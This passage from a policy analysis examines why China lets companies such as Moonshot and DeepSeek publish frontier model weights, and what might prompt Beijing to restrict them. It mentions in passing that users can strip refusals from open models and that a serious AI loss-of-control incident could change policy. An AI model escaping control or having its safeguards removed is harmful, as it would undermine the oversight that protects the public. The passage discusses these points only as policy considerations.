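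China is also ahead of the United States in releasing powerful models openly, which this argument leaves out. American companies encountered Mythos-level hacking ability in models they could monitor and withdraw. Moonshot appears to have been the first to publish the weights of a model at about that level, so any harm specific to open release may well appear first with a Chinese model. Chinese developers can also discover new dangers themselves, as MiniMax did when it tested its M4 model.

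### Do open weights serve Beijing's idea of security?

Cheung and Wang argue that open release looks like a sacrifice of security only if security is defined narrowly. The Chinese leadership counts sovereignty and economic development as part of national security, so officials deciding whether to ban open release would see risks either way. A criminal might misuse a published model, but a ban could leave Chinese organizations dependent on a supplier that can cut them off. Cheung and Wang think this is why concerns about open weights have not yet changed the policy.

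There is good evidence that people close to the leadership have thought about the benefits of open models. The newsletter China Policy cites two articles from the Party journal *Qiushi*. In February 2025 Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote that open source was central to DeepSeek's popularity, because developers could adapt its models without paying the full cost of training. In May 2026 the journal's economics editors and a research institute called open source a way to "concentrate collective force". Beijing has therefore not overlooked open models, but understanding their benefits does not show that it has measured their dangers.

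Cheung and Wang's argument also proves less than it first seems to, because such a broad idea of security could justify almost any policy. Sovereignty explains why officials want Chinese organizations to have the weights, but the explanation for letting everyone else have them too must include the influence and business that China gains abroad.

If those gains drive the policy, Beijing should tighten it when they shrink. The Takshashila Institution predicts gradual restrictions from about late 2028. By then, it expects a few large companies to dominate the Chinese market and foreign developers to depend on Chinese cloud services, and it thinks further free models may do little more to undercut American prices. None of these conditions concerns how dangerous the models are, although Takshashila expects security worries to add to the pressure for restrictions.

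Takshashila says Beijing cannot restrict releases before the market consolidates, because it can coordinate five companies but not seven hundred. This argument is not very convincing for frontier models, since only a handful of Chinese companies make them and the commerce ministry had already met three of those companies by July. The ministry also proposed its licences two years before the date Takshashila gives, although those for open release are automatic.

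The Strategist reports that Sheehan considers open source too politically useful for the Party to give up. It also points out that Xi's phrase "open source and openness" is broad enough to let Beijing withdraw the best models and still keep its promise. Beijing could do this without giving up open source if companies kept publishing smaller models.

### What does the absence of a ban prove?

Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must not have seen it as an unacceptable risk. This follows only if officials knew enough about the models and had time to act, and if someone in government was responsible for the decision.

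Officials may not have been paying attention to open models. In April, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* predicted that Beijing would do little about companies' move towards closed models, because it was "fundamentally hardware-pilled", or fixated on chips. If Beijing cared so little whether models were open, its silence about open ones is weak evidence of how it views their risks. Webster himself thinks DeepSeek probably showed many Chinese officials that their country was not as far behind as they had believed. If they did not expect a Chinese company to build R1, they are unlikely to have judged its dangers in advance.

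Formal procedures may also have been too slow. Chinese officials took about four months to prohibit Meta's purchase of Manus. A government can still undo a purchase after that long, unlike a release of model weights, and Moonshot published K3's weights only eleven days after the hosted model. Slow procedures are not a full explanation, however, because officials can make an informal request in a single phone call. Beijing has also moved fairly quickly to keep control of Chinese technology. 荣 notes that new State Council rules on Chinese companies' investments abroad took effect on 1 July, about half a year after the Manus deal became public.

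The lack of test results is the most serious gap. The CAC's required tests focus on content, and the commerce ministry does not routinely ask at registration how well a model can hack. K3 is a partial exception, because an official who read the British and American assessment before the weights came out would have learned that K3 was well behind the best American models. That was a reasonable argument for letting the release go ahead.

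The same inaction therefore means more in some cases than in others:

| Release | What officials could have known | What their inaction suggests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Probably little, since its ability surprised many of them | Almost nothing about their view of the risks |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | That powerful open models might need limits, which officials began discussing that month | They were not alarmed enough to act, or not ready |
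| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Foreign test results, shortly before the weights came out | They may have found its hacking ability tolerable |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | That it met the draft's size limit, and probably that Moonshot was about to release it | They tolerated it more deliberately, but not necessarily after a safety review |

The change in the last row began in October. On the 22nd, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The article calls this an approval, but registering only informs the ministry. Even so, officials can no longer easily say that they did not know about these releases. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine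 Thorbecke describes the government as allowing the flow of models to continue while showing that it could stop it.

Even if the Chinese officials who allow a model's open release were well informed about the risks, it would still be unclear whether they thought the model was safe or thought it was dangerous but worth the risk.

Webster's doubt that there is a puzzle also applies here. Cheung and Wang mention Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed a model as capable as K3 to be released with open weights. He would have reason to be surprised only if Chinese leaders saw the danger as he does. Webster would rather foreigners studied how Chinese politics works than asked why it has not met their expectations. The United States has not banned open weights either, so China's policy may need less explanation than it seems to.

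This objection was stronger before the summer of 2026. By July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials were themselves discussing limits. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that the options they were discussing went as far as barring public release. Chinese scholars have also proposed bans on publishing some models.

### What could change Beijing's mind?

In July several analysts thought limits might come soon. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models became nearly as risky as Mythos, China might "make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. The CNAS article, published in The Wire China, argued that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models neared the frontier. Trivium China said Beijing was already moving to restrict how far its open models could spread.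 The October draft partly supported their view. But K3.1 Pro then reached roughly the hacking ability of Mythos 5 and was released anyway, so greater capability was not enough by itself to cause a clampdown.

A cyber disaster might alarm Beijing. Webster suggests that one traced to a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those China faced over Covid, and that officials might also fear for critical systems at home. An attack on a Chinese power grid would probably matter more to them than one on a foreign company. But investigators would have to establish which model the attackers had used, and people who run downloaded weights leave no record with the developer. A Chinese model could therefore contribute to a disaster without anyone proving it. A strong suspicion might still alarm Beijing, even if it was wrong.

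Proof that a model had helped someone develop a biological or chemical weapon could also change the policy. Webster thinks a laboratory proof of concept might be enough to get leaders' attention. That would be a much better way to learn of the danger than an outbreak, but Chinese authorities would need to commission such studies or take foreign ones seriously.

A serious loss-of-control incident could have a similar effect even if it happened in the United States. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Webster that a major incident might lead Beijing to stop only the most advanced open releases. The present policy could also end if Chinese models overtook American ones. The Strategist argues that keeping the best models closed could then make strategic sense. Beijing would be restricting them because they had become too valuable to give away, even if they were no more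 dangerous than before.

After an incident, officials might decide that measures short of a ban were enough. Webster notes that developers can leave dangerous information out of training data and teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. He adds that Chinese rules already cover many stages of development, from training data to the finished service. But filtering training data works better against biological risks than against hacking, as Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro showed, and users can remove refusals from any open model.

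The Takshashila Institution describes several other options. Companies could offer a model through their own services first and publish the weights six months later, so that defenders could use the hosted model to find and repair flaws before attackers could download the weights. A delay would help much less with weapons, because instructions for making a pathogen are just as dangerous six months later. Companies could also publish a model but withhold the software that lets it use tools and act on its own. That would slow down some users, but skilled ones could write the software themselves.

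Beijing could also require commercial licences for using the largest models abroad while leaving smaller ones free. This would give the government influence over foreign companies, but a criminal with a copy of the weights would ignore the licence. None of these measures would affect a model that is already public, such as K3.1 Pro.
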